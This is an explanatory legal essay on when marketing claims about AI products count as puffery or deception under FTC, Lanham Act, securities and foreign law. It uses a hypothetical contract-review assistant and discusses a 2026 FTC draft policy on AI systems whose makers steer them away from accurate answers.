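# Puffery and deception in the marketing of AI capabilities

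## The legal terms: puffery, deception and substantiation

Puffery is a boast so vague, or so plainly a matter of opinion, that courts assume no reasonable buyer relies on it. Deception is a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choice. Sellers of artificial intelligence (AI), like other sellers, may use puffery but may not deceive. In the United States, the main prohibition is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers unfair or deceptive business practices in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and judges AI products by the same test as other products.

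Take an imaginary AI assistant that reads contracts for small companies and flags the clauses that could hurt them. Its maker advertises it with four statements:

- "The smartest assistant ever."
- "A better way to review contracts."
- "Trained on a million contracts marked up by lawyers."
- "Finds 95% of risky clauses."

"The smartest assistant ever" is almost certainly puffery, since it specifies no task or measure. In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), a federal appeal over a pizza slogan, the Fifth Circuit cited an earlier ruling that "the most advanced home gaming system in the universe" was puffery.

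"A better way to review contracts" is puffery too, as long as it stands alone. If the maker prints it under a chart comparing the product's error rate with a rival's, "better" becomes a claim that can be checked, and a court may treat the slogan as a statement of fact.

The line about a million contracts makes two claims. The express claim, which it states in words or figures, is about the training data and may be true. Many readers will also conclude that the assistant spots problems about as well as a lawyer does. This is an implied claim, which the audience takes from the advertisement as a whole although no sentence states it. The FTC's advice to advertisers illustrates the difference with a mouthwash. "Prevents colds" is an express claim, while "kills the germs that cause colds" implies that the mouthwash prevents them. An advertiser needs proof for both express and implied claims.

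The claim "finds 95% of risky clauses" is specific and measurable, so the seller needs substantiation, which is the evidence a seller has for an objective claim when making it. The FTC can act against a seller that never measured this rate, even if 95% later proves correct, because buyers assume that a stated figure has been measured.

### The 1983 test for deception

The FTC's test comes from a letter. In October 1983 its chairman, James C. Miller III, wrote to Representative John Dingell, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, to explain how the agency would enforce the ban on deception. Two commissioners dissented. In that letter, the Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) drew three requirements from its decided cases:

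1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material.

Under the first requirement, the Commission does not have to find that the advertisement actually fooled anyone. An omission can also meet the requirement. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so the maker of a contract assistant that skips scanned pages could deceive buyers by not disclosing this, even if all its published statements are true.

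The reasonable-consumer standard protects sellers from far-fetched readings. The Commission's example is a buyer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an advertisement can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings is liable for the false one. The Commission also judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and one aimed at the terminally ill by how it affects an ordinary member of that group. By the same reasoning, the line about lawyers' markings could be acceptable in a pitch to corporate counsel, who know that training data guarantees little, but could mislead a bakery owner.

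The Commission generally does not pursue puffery, meaning exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also generally leaves alone honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. An opinion loses this protection if the speaker does not hold it or if the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. Context can also remove the protection. When the seller of a television antenna defended the phrase "electronic miracle" as puffery, the Commission rejected that defense because the phrase made the other inflated claims around it more believable.

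Materiality is often the easiest element for the agency to establish. It presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to advertise something buyers do not care about. Depending on the facts, it also presumes materiality for information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, efficacy and cost. Implied claims require more care, and sometimes a consumer survey or testimony. The 95% figure would be presumed material on its face.

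Four decades later the test is still in use. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems that their makers steer away from accurate answers. The proposal started from what AI companies had told buyers, explicitly and implicitly, in their marketing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, notes that under the proposal a wrong output does not necessarily raise a Section 5 problem, but misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are may well do so. The contract assistant can miss a clause without its maker having deceived anyone, but the maker may be deceiving buyers if it advertises that the assistant misses one clause in twenty when it actually misses three in ten.

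### Where the puffery defence comes from

Lawyers usually trace the puffery defence to an English contract case in which it failed. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler three times daily for two weeks. It added that it had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank to show its sincerity. According to Australian Contract Law's *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball*, Mrs Carlill bought an inhaler, used it as directed, caught influenza and claimed the reward, but the company refused to pay.

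In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal in December 1892 and reported in 1893, the company's lawyers argued, among many other things, that the offer was a mere puff. Lord Justice Lindley answered that the advertisement mentioned the bank deposit to persuade readers that the offer was serious. Lord Justice Bowen asked how an ordinary member of the public would read the advertisement. He added that people who make extravagant promises probably do so because it pays, and that the extravagance does not release them from those promises.

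Mrs Carlill was enforcing a promise, so she did not have to show deception. Similarly, if the maker of the contract assistant offered £100 for every risky clause the tool missed, the offer could bind the maker even if it looked absurd. The FTC asks instead whether a claim is deceptive, but it also starts from the ordinary reader, and a boast still loses its protection once the seller attaches something definite to it.

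American courts have since turned the idea into a rule about what counts as a statement of fact. The Fifth Circuit described two forms of puffery: an exaggerated, blustering boast that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on, and a claim of general superiority so vague that it amounts to opinion. It also quoted a leading textbook's blunter description of puffery as the seller's "privilege to lie his head off, so long as he says nothing specific".

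### Who can challenge a claim

Others besides the FTC can challenge AI marketing claims. Competitors can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can act when the audience is shareholders. Their recent cases often concern AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a product or company uses, or what that AI can do. The advertising industry also runs a private forum, the National Advertising Division, to settle disputes without a court.

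| Challenger | Law or forum | What the challenger must show |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Section 5 | A material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers; for an objective claim, the lack of a reasonable basis can be enough |
| State attorneys general | State consumer law | Varies by state; in California, a false or misleading claim, though the attorney general can first demand the seller's evidence |
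| Competitors | Lanham Act | A false or misleading statement of fact, material to buyers, that has injured or is likely to injure the competitor; also evidence of consumers' reactions, unless the statement is literally false |
| Consumers | State consumer law | Varies by state; in California, a claim that is actually false or misleading, since missing evidence alone is not enough |
| Investors | Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), and SEC Rule 10b-5 | Among other things, a materially false or misleading statement and a culpable state of mind |
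| SEC | Federal securities laws | A materially misleading statement to investors; the state of mind it must prove depends on the provision |
| National Advertising Division | Voluntary self-regulation | Grounds for a complaint that a national or regional advertisement deceives; the advertiser takes part by choice |

Investors who sue face a heavy burden. Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025), a law firm's alert, describes a suit over a software company's AI claims. A federal court in California dismissed the suit, partly because the investors had not adequately alleged that executives knew their statements were false. Federal prosecutors in New York have also brought criminal fraud charges against two executives over claims about their companies' AI.

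The FTC also doesn't pursue every case it could prove. It concentrates on national advertising, health and safety, and claims that consumers would have trouble checking for themselves. Claims about a contract assistant's accuracy are in the last group, because a buyer who relies on the tool never sees the clauses it missed.

### One sentence, several outcomes

If the maker published "finds 95% of risky clauses" without running any test, the FTC would have a strong case. The figure is an express, objective claim, the agency may presume it is material, and the maker had no basis for it.

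A small company in California that bought the assistant would probably lose on the same facts. In the California Court of Appeal's *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003), a campaign group sued the seller of 50 homeopathic remedies. Its expert testified against homeopathy in general, but the group tested none of the products. It asked the court to make the seller prove that the remedies worked. The court refused because California's legislature had given only prosecutors the power to demand an advertiser's evidence. A private plaintiff has to show that the claim is false or misleading.

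Plaintiffs carry that burden even when the advertisement gives an exact figure. A buyer of the supplement SeroVital sued over a promised 682% mean increase in growth hormone. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal because the complaint gave no facts to show that the number was wrong, according to Justia's summary of *Kwan v. Sanmedica Int'l* (2017). As in California, plaintiffs suing under Illinois's Consumer Fraud Act must prove that a claim is actually false, according to an article on JD Supra.

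The California judges thought their rule fair because anyone could buy the remedies and test them. That reasoning applies less well to AI products. To test the contract assistant, a buyer needs contracts in which a lawyer has already found every risky clause. The maker may also have replaced the underlying model since the advertisement ran.

The law is less clear if the maker writes "independent tests show" before the number. The FTC holds advertisers to at least the level of evidence they say they have, so a maker that invented the tests would lose against the FTC. Private plaintiffs could plausibly argue that the reference to tests is itself false. But when the Ninth Circuit (2017) considered a "clinically proven" slimming product, it said California law had not settled the closely related question of whether a buyer could challenge such wording without affirmative evidence against it.

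Competitors suing under the Lanham Act also generally cannot win just by showing that a claim lacks substantiation, according to Tushnet (2014), a law professor writing on the SeroVital case. She notes an exception in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey. A rival would need to run its own test and show that the assistant falls short of 95%. In *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014), the Supreme Court limited false-advertising suits under the Act to plaintiffs with an injury to their commercial reputation or sales, and added that a business misled by its supplier into buying an inferior product does not qualify. A law firm that bought the assistant because of the 95% claim would therefore have to rely on state law or its contract.

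A company can prove that a rival's advertising is misleading and still lose in court. Papa John's ended advertisements about its fresh dough and tomato sauce with the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The advertisements' factual claims were true, but the evidence at trial showed no measurable difference in the pizza. A jury found the advertisements misleading, and the trial court awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75 and banned the slogan. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the slogan was misleading in those advertisements but reversed because Pizza Hut had offered no evidence that the message influenced what people bought. The FTC might not have needed that evidence, because it presumes that some claims are material.

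### The order of the questions

Any analysis has to begin by identifying an advertisement's representations, which is also the first step in the FTC's policy on food advertising. This comes first because the proof required depends on what buyers take the advertisement to mean. For example, "trained on a million contracts marked up by lawyers" might need proof of the assistant's accuracy, or only of its training data.

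The next step is to decide whether that message is puffery. Some extra rules apply to features that do not exist yet and to statements to investors. If the message is an objective claim, the seller must identify the evidence it held when it made the claim. The last step is to compare that evidence with the claim, because a test on tidy sample contracts may be sound and still fail to support a promise about the contracts customers actually sign.

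## Working out what an advertisement tells its audience

The FTC and the courts judge an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message it leaves with a reasonable member of its audience. In a 1963 case about Bayer aspirin, the federal appeals court in New York wrote that a judge should view an advertisement as an entire mosaic rather than look at each tile separately. An advertisement can therefore deceive even if every sentence in it is true.

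In the 1980s Kraft advertised its cheese slices by stressing children's need for calcium and saying that five ounces of milk went into each slice. Each slice did use that much milk, but processing left only about 70% of the calcium. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that viewers would expect a slice to contain all the calcium in the milk. In *Kraft, Inc. v. FTC* (1992) the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld that reading.

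The maker of the contract assistant could make the same mistake with the line "trained on a million contracts marked up by lawyers". The line describes the training data when it appears in a table of technical specifications, but under a photograph of a lawyer with a red pen and the headline "Never miss a clause again", it suggests that the assistant reads contracts as well as a lawyer does.

Qualifiers such as "up to" often do little to change the impression an advertisement gives. According to JD Supra, Arise Virtual Solutions advertised customer service work from home that paid "up to $18 per hour". The FTC alleged that people took this as what they were likely to earn, and that virtually nobody earned that much. A claim that an AI tool "finds up to 95% of risky clauses" would likewise invite buyers to expect 95%.

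### Names, demonstrations and omissions

A product's name is part of its message. Thompson Medical sold an aspirin-free pain-relief rub called Aspercreme. In 1984 the Commission found that the company's advertising, including the name, led consumers to think the rub contained aspirin, and ordered the company to disclose that it did not. AI products raise the same issue when the name describes an ability, as in the disputes over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" and a "robot lawyer".

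Advertisers also make claims through demonstrations. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a television commercial in which a shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper enough for a razor to clear it in one stroke. The film crew had actually scraped loose sand off plexiglass, and real sandpaper needed to soak for about 80 minutes. The Court held that the hidden substitution was deceptive even if the cream could shave sandpaper, because the advertiser had told viewers they were watching proof.

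By that reasoning, an AI company that shows its assistant marking up a contract in ten seconds is also claiming that the recording shows an ordinary run, since viewers will assume it does. If staff picked the best of thirty attempts or corrected the result by hand, the company should say so.

Omissions are harder to judge because there are no words to interpret. Sometimes the Commission presumes what buyers take for granted, such as that a product works. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) points out that at other times it wants evidence. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to early 2021, cites a 1976 case in which the Commission refused to infer, without evidence, that tourists believed unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska were handmade by Alaska Natives.

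### When a tribunal wants a survey

The Seventh Circuit rejected Kraft's argument that the Commission could not find an implied claim without a consumer survey. The Commission may rely on its own reading if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. If the claim is less clear, the Commission needs outside evidence, such as consumer testimony or a survey.

ECM BioFilms sold an additive that it claimed made plastic biodegradable. The word alone does not specify how long the process takes, so the Federal Trade Commission used surveys to determine what consumers understood by it. The Commission found that a significant minority expected the plastic to break down within about five years, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the finding in 2017.

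European Union law gives judges more freedom to decide for themselves how an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, would understand an advertisement. National courts usually do this without a survey, though they may order one if they find the question difficult.

Suppose the FTC uses a survey to find out whether the line about lawyers' markings implies that the assistant performs as well as a lawyer. The researchers first recruit people who might buy such software, say 400 small-business owners. Corporate lawyers would be the wrong sample because they would read the line differently.

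The researchers then divide the 400 at random. Half see the real advertisement, and the other half, the control group, see the same advertisement with a neutral line, such as "reads contracts in minutes", in place of the disputed one. Everyone first answers an open question about what the advertisement communicates, then more pointed questions that include a "no opinion" choice so that people do not feel obliged to guess.

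Suppose 90 of the 200 people who saw the real advertisement (45%) answer that the assistant does about as well as a lawyer, and 50 of the 200 people in the control group (25%) give the same answer. The researchers then attribute the difference, 20 percentage points, to the disputed line. The other 25 percentage points reflect guessing, the rest of the advertisement, and what people already believed about AI. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed all 45 percentage points to the line.

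If the photograph of the lawyer is also in dispute, the control version must omit it too. Otherwise, subtracting the control group's results will remove part of the effect the survey is meant to measure.

There is no fixed percentage of buyers that an advertisement must mislead to be deceptive. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, the Sixth Circuit wrote that it would struggle to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 10% or 15% of buyers.

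The FTC used this kind of comparison in a study it published in 2012. Some participants saw an advertisement for windows "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, while others saw the same advertisement without the words "up to". The two groups understood the advertisement in much the same way.

### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

The Commission developed these rules in cases about individual advertisers, but the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the July proposal on steered AI systems, draws a single implied claim from a whole industry's marketing. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, aimed partly at state AI laws, required the Commission to write the statement. On July 1 the FTC (2026) announced that it had voted 2–0 to publish the draft and invited comments until July 31.

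The agency does not appear to have finalized the draft by early December 2026, four months after comments closed. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as the agency's least binding tool and notes that asking for public comment on a draft of one is unusual.

The Commission begins its argument by quoting marketing slogans from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". It also reasons that companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems. It concludes that the companies have told users, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". This supposed promise covers what a system tries to do, not how often it succeeds.

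The Commission also points to consumers' trust in AI, arguing that people have learned to rely on it for education, health, finance and personal relationships, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. It adds that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces that figure to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. The Commission infers that users reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the Commission as writing that consumers "have no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological aims distort the outputs.

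A company that designs its system to give worse answers to serve another goal, and does not tell users, is therefore likely to be deceiving them. The main example is a developer who secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. The company's motive makes no difference, whether it is profit, political influence, or compliance with a state law such as Colorado's, which the Commission thinks could push companies to alter accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.

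The contract assistant shows how the draft treats different failures:

| What happens | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| The assistant misreads a badly worded lease and misses a risky clause | An ordinary error, which does not by itself raise a Section 5 problem |
| The maker understates how often the assistant misses clauses | A misstated error rate, which may well be deceptive |
| A chain of landlords pays the maker to train the assistant to pass over clauses in its leases | Undisclosed steering, which is likely to be deceptive |

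Paid steering could be deceptive even if the advertised accuracy figure were true. Suppressing a few warnings might hardly change average accuracy over thousands of contracts, but the small firms that sign the affected leases would not get the impartial reading they expected.

The draft exempts limits that developers impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect.

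### The dispute over what users expect

Groups that rarely agree criticised the draft. *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and signed by eight other organisations, asked the Commission to withdraw the draft. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), made the same request. Sayyed supported parts of the draft but wanted its central argument rewritten. Many critics also raised free-speech objections, which are separate from the question of what users expect.

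The most damaging complaint is about the Commission's evidence. The digital-rights groups point out that it cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it states in the same document that companies must substantiate their own claims. Sayyed argues that the slogans are too varied to make any single promise clear on their face, and many look to him like puffery. If he is right, the Commission would need outside evidence for each company under *Kraft*.

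As Sayyed notes, the 90% figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but it isn't evidence of what they think developers trained the systems to do. Someone who never checks an answer might still assume that the developer balanced accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The Commission itself accepts that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that this is often consistent with what users expect.

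There is little case law to rely on. In a March 2026 letter, the technology policy group TechFreedom (2026) wrote that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. Those cases mostly concerned specific claims about what a product could do, which are easier to interpret than a promise inferred from slogans.

Critics also note that AI companies advertise different aims. The draft's footnotes quote xAI describing its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic describing its model Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The digital-rights groups argue that customers choose between these different promises. ACT, a trade association for app developers, similarly wants the Commission to consider each product's purpose, audience and disclosures.

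This objection is only partly convincing. A buyer of either product would expect a true answer to a factual question, since "truth-seeking" and "accurate" both imply that. But the slogans differ on what the system should refuse or soften, so buyers across the industry are unlikely to share a single expectation about that.

The digital-rights groups' deeper objection is that "accuracy" has no single meaning for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They contrast it with a system that classifies medical images, whose answers researchers can compare with known diagnoses. Individual facts in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong, but the groups see no clear way to call the model's behaviour as a whole accurate. They add that, in the strict technical sense, a language model is accurate when it matches the statistical patterns of its training text, which can itself be false.

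*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, describes asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King, while Claude and Gemini both chose King and Henry Ford, in different orders. The question has no correct answer that a developer could have steered a chatbot away from.

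The critique also argues that no version of a model is free of its developer's choices. Someone has to decide, for example, when a model should guess and when it should admit that it does not know. The maker of the contract assistant faces a similar decision, because setting it to flag fewer harmless clauses will probably make it miss more risky ones. Whether a buyer considers that an improvement depends on whether they are more worried about false alarms or about signing a bad lease.

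These difficulties matter less for questions with a clear answer, like whether a contract contains an automatic renewal clause. Sayyed suggests limiting the policy to things that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. The policy would then still cover the paid steering of the contract assistant, but not the list of influential Americans.

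The comment file contains less support for the draft policy statement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, called the draft an important step and wanted it to also cover hidden foreign influence. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites a Pew survey finding that about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. It also cites Pew's finding that people clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries only 1% of the time, and an experiment in which participants found AI-written text about as trustworthy as human writing.

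FDD filed its comment on July 31, the same day as Sayyed and the digital-rights groups, so it does not respond directly to theirs. Its evidence suggests that steering could do more harm, because people who do not check sources cannot easily detect it. But like the 90% figure, this evidence measures trust, not beliefs about a developer's aims.

The Commission's older rules on omissions give it a better reply, because buyers take some things for granted without any advertisement. Someone who asks a chatbot when a law took effect surely expects it to try to give the right date, and few judges would demand a survey to prove this. The reply is much weaker for advice about a marriage or a disputed question of history. It also does not answer Sayyed's complaint about the exceptions, since a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal does not get the requested answer either. The Commission would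 need evidence that users expect safety limits but not other kinds of steering.

A survey could settle much of this. One group would see a company's real marketing, and a control group would see the same pages without the language about truth and accuracy. Both would say what they think the system does when accuracy conflicts with safety, politeness or the law. If the groups gave the same answers, the marketing would not be the source of the expectation, and the Commission would have to base its case on omissions. Sayyed notes that the Commission could also use its power to demand information from companies before finalising the policy.

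### Whether a warning changes the message

Many AI products carry a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Whether the warning protects the seller depends on what else the seller has claimed. Under FTC guidance, a disclosure may qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one. Britain's advertising code similarly allows a qualification to clarify a claim but not to contradict it.

A general warning that an AI assistant can make mistakes is almost useless beside the claim that it "finds 95% of risky clauses". The warning is true whether the assistant misses 5% of them or 30%, so it gives a buyer no reason to revise the figure. "Tested on typed English-language leases" is a real qualification, because a buyer with handwritten or French contracts can see from it that the figure may not apply. If the assistant "may miss most risky clauses", the maker would have to change the headline rather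 than add that as a disclaimer, because the two statements contradict each other.

A warning that the system can make mistakes is even less help against a charge of steering. A user who reads it will naturally assume that the system was designed to answer correctly, and the Commission says a company that steers answers betrays that expectation. Steptoe reports that generalised or boilerplate disclaimers are unlikely to satisfy the Commission. A company would have to disclose that it designed the system to put certain objectives ahead of what users ask for and expect. The draft offers little guidance on how to word this disclosure.

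A disclaimer's placement matters as well as its wording. Under *Removatron International Corp. v. FTC* (1989), a federal appeal about a hair-removal machine, a disclaimer must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change the apparent meaning of the claim and leave an accurate impression. The 2026 draft follows that standard. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service fails it, and that a single notice later moved into fine print probably does too. The more a system differs from what users would assume, the more visible and persistent the disclosure has to be.

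An Australian case shows that fine print may not correct the impression an advertisement's headline gives. The internet provider TPG advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month in large type, and disclosed in much smaller type that customers also had to rent a home telephone line for another A$30. In 2013 the High Court of Australia held that the trial judge had been right to focus on the dominant message, even though many consumers know that such offers come with conditions.

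Even prominent warnings can fail to correct a misleading impression. The FTC tested advertisements that paired glowing testimonials with a clear disclosure that the results were not typical, or with a stronger warning that readers were unlikely to get similar results. Neither wording did enough to stop people from treating the testimonials as representative. The Commission also found Kraft's advertisements misleading even after the company added the 70% calcium figure in small type.

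An AI product also keeps making an impression on users after the sale. FDD cites a study in which users placed more trust in systems that sounded confident, even when the confidence was unjustified. Fluent, assured answers can therefore weaken the effect of a small warning under the text box. A seller who relies on such a warning should test it on users of the working product, with a control group that does not see it.

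Courts have begun to consider AI warnings, though mostly outside advertising law. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost in a Georgia state court. The court reasoned in part that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's general warnings and the chatbot's messages during the session that it could not open the document.

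In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. The chatbot had linked to another page of the airline's website that gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known to trust one part of the site over another.

These decisions are about single answers, not claims about a product as a whole. *Walters* suggests that specific, timely warnings may help a company when someone relies on one doubtful output. The decision is much less helpful to a company that advertised a success rate it never measured, because a buyer can know that any one answer might be wrong and still believe the rate.

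Regulators can also object that a warning is too weak. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for allegedly not warning users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026, after DeepSeek committed to making its warnings clearer.

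## Deciding whether a claim is puffery

Once a court determines what message an advertisement conveys, it asks whether that message is a statement of fact or only a boast. In its pizza ruling, the Fifth Circuit defined a statement of fact as a claim that is true or false and that someone could check against evidence. A seller doesn't need proof for a boast that doesn't meet this definition.

Judges consider whether the claim is measurable, how specific it is, whether it sounds like fact or opinion, its context, and how much its audience knows. No single factor is decisive, and judges sometimes disagree about whether the same word is puffery.

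### Numbers and other specifics

In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed Co.* (1997), rival growers sued the sellers of Bonsai, a slow-growing lawn grass, under the Lanham Act over the slogans "Less is More" and "50% Less Mowing". The trial judge dismissed both as puffery. The Ninth Circuit agreed about "Less is More" but held that "50% Less Mowing" was a specific, measurable claim.

The trial judge had called the mowing figure puffery because the sellers named no competitor and did not explain the basis for the number. The Ninth Circuit rejected both reasons, because a claim can be factual without naming a competitor and the sellers had cited tests at their own research farm. By the same logic, "finds 95% of risky clauses" would not be puffery just because the contract assistant's maker left out which competitors' tools it beat or who did the counting.

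In a headline above a bar chart of grass clippings, the sellers also promised "proof" that Bonsai saves time and money. The data came from one spring, soon after planting, when young Bonsai starts growing about a month later than similar grasses. The advertisement disclosed which months the data covered, but the court thought a jury could still read the chart as a claim about mature grass all year round. It sent the case back for trial.

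A claim can be factual without including a number. The Ninth Circuit also said that sellers are liable for misdescribing a product's "specific or absolute characteristics", which would cover claims that use words such as "never" and "every".

### What surrounds the claim

When Pizza Hut sued over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", the Fifth Circuit held that the slogan was puffery on its own. The court reasoned that nobody can measure "better" when it describes taste, and that joining two unmeasurable phrases does not make them measurable.

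Papa John's also used the slogan to close advertisements about its sauce and dough. Those advertisements contrasted its fresh-packed tomatoes with competitors' remanufactured paste, and its filtered water with the tap water used by the "biggest chain". These comparisons gave viewers concrete reasons to think the ingredients were better, so the court treated the slogan in those advertisements as a statement of fact.

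Naming a competitor can have a similar effect. The discount marketplace Temu allegedly told influencers to describe its clothes as "cheaper and way better quality" than those of its rival Shein. Tushnet (2026), in *Temu's "cheaper and way better quality than Shein" claims were potentially falsifiable*, reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Washington, D.C. rejected puffery as a reason to dismiss Shein's false-advertising claim. Anyone can check whether the clothes are cheaper, and that statement appeared right beside the one about quality. Shoppers might also assume that an influencer wearing the clothes had compared them with Shein's.

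The judge added that "quality" is less vague for fast fashion than for most products, because one cheap garment can be better than another in only a limited number of ways. Tushnet sympathises with the ruling but notes that not every court would agree. If other courts follow it, a vague word will be riskier in marketing for a tool that does one job than for a general chatbot.

### What the audience knows

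Two courts reached opposite conclusions about "1080p", a display standard used to market televisions. In 2008 a federal court in California treated Mitsubishi's "1080p" label as puffery because the term meant something only to engineers and the buyer had simply wanted a top-of-the-line set. A year later, in a suit against Sony, a federal court in Michigan pointed out that Sony had put "1080p" on a specification sheet for consumers, which suggested that the term was not puffery.

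Tushnet (2019) argues in *On Puffery* that the California court was wrong because the term has an exact meaning and buyers can rely on it without understanding it, just as patients rely on a drug without knowing how it works.

AI companies' benchmark scores raise the same problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and few buyers know what a particular one contains. They may still choose the product with the higher score, and the company's claim to have achieved that score is either true or false. Tushnet's view seems better here, because otherwise a seller would gain protection by making its claims harder to understand.

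When an advertisement is aimed at professionals, how they understand it counts for more. In the Bonsai case, the Ninth Circuit considered a survey of landscape contractors more informative than one of the general public.

### Recent rulings

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a boast about AI is puffery. When lawyers for iPhone buyers asked a judge in May 2026 to approve a settlement with Apple over its AI advertising, they wrote that there were "few trial court opinions and virtually no appellate court opinions" on AI products, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). Rulings in investors' cases have differed. The California dismissal that Barnes & Thornburg described rested partly on puffery. A Delaware judge, however, refused to excuse false claims about a supposedly working AI product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects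 AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

Most of the guidance for AI sellers therefore comes from cases about ordinary software. In *Intuit Inc. v. HRB Tax Group, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), the tax company H&R Block challenged advertisements in which its rival TurboTax promised an "expert final review" and told customers they could be "100% confident it's done right". H&R Block alleged that customers had to request the review, and that the expert often only answered their questions.

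The judge found it barely plausible that customers would expect an automatic check of the whole return, reasoning that nobody could otherwise be sure it contained no errors. She still dismissed Block's claims because Block had not adequately alleged that this misunderstanding affected what people bought. The ruling suggests that a court may take "100%" literally when a seller attaches it to a described service, although the judge did not decide the case on puffery grounds.

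*ChowNow, Inc. v. Owner.com*, decided in the Northern District of California in January 2026, involved restaurant software. Owner.com had published customer-review scores for itself and ChowNow that it called "current as of 2025", but one listed ChowNow at 4.0 when its score had allegedly risen to 4.6. The judge let that claim proceed. She dismissed ChowNow's challenge to two performance figures, a "2-4x conversion rate" and "+85% reorders", because ChowNow had alleged only that they lacked support, not that they were false.

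Even a word that sounds like an opinion, such as "fair", can lead to a trial. Papaya Gaming advertised its mobile games as "fair" and "skill-based". In October 2025, Tushnet reports, a federal judge in New York ruled that claims about bots in those games had to go to trial. Someone playing for money could take "fair" to mean that the opponent is not secretly a bot.

An online referral service for retirement homes also tried to get a suit dismissed by arguing that phrases such as "expert consultation" and "comprehensive directories" were puffery or true, but the court refused. Tushnet (2025) explains in *Landing page that misdirected searchers away from real senior living community* that the court read the phrases together and in their full context.

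Buyers sued Apple over dust that got into its computers, and in 2019 a federal court in California held that "highest quality" and "works the way you expect" were puffery. According to Midpage's summary, "rigorous testing" could be a factual claim, but the buyers had not explained precisely enough why it was false. Under this approach, "reliable" alone would probably count as puffery, while "rigorously tested for reliability" might not.

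The advertising industry's own forum, the National Advertising Division, interprets such words more strictly. The lawyer Gonzalo Mon describes several of its decisions in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*. In one, a company had advertised a smart refrigerator that "automatically recognizes" food so that owners "always know" what is inside. The refrigerator recognised only 37 items, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. The company agreed to drop the claims.

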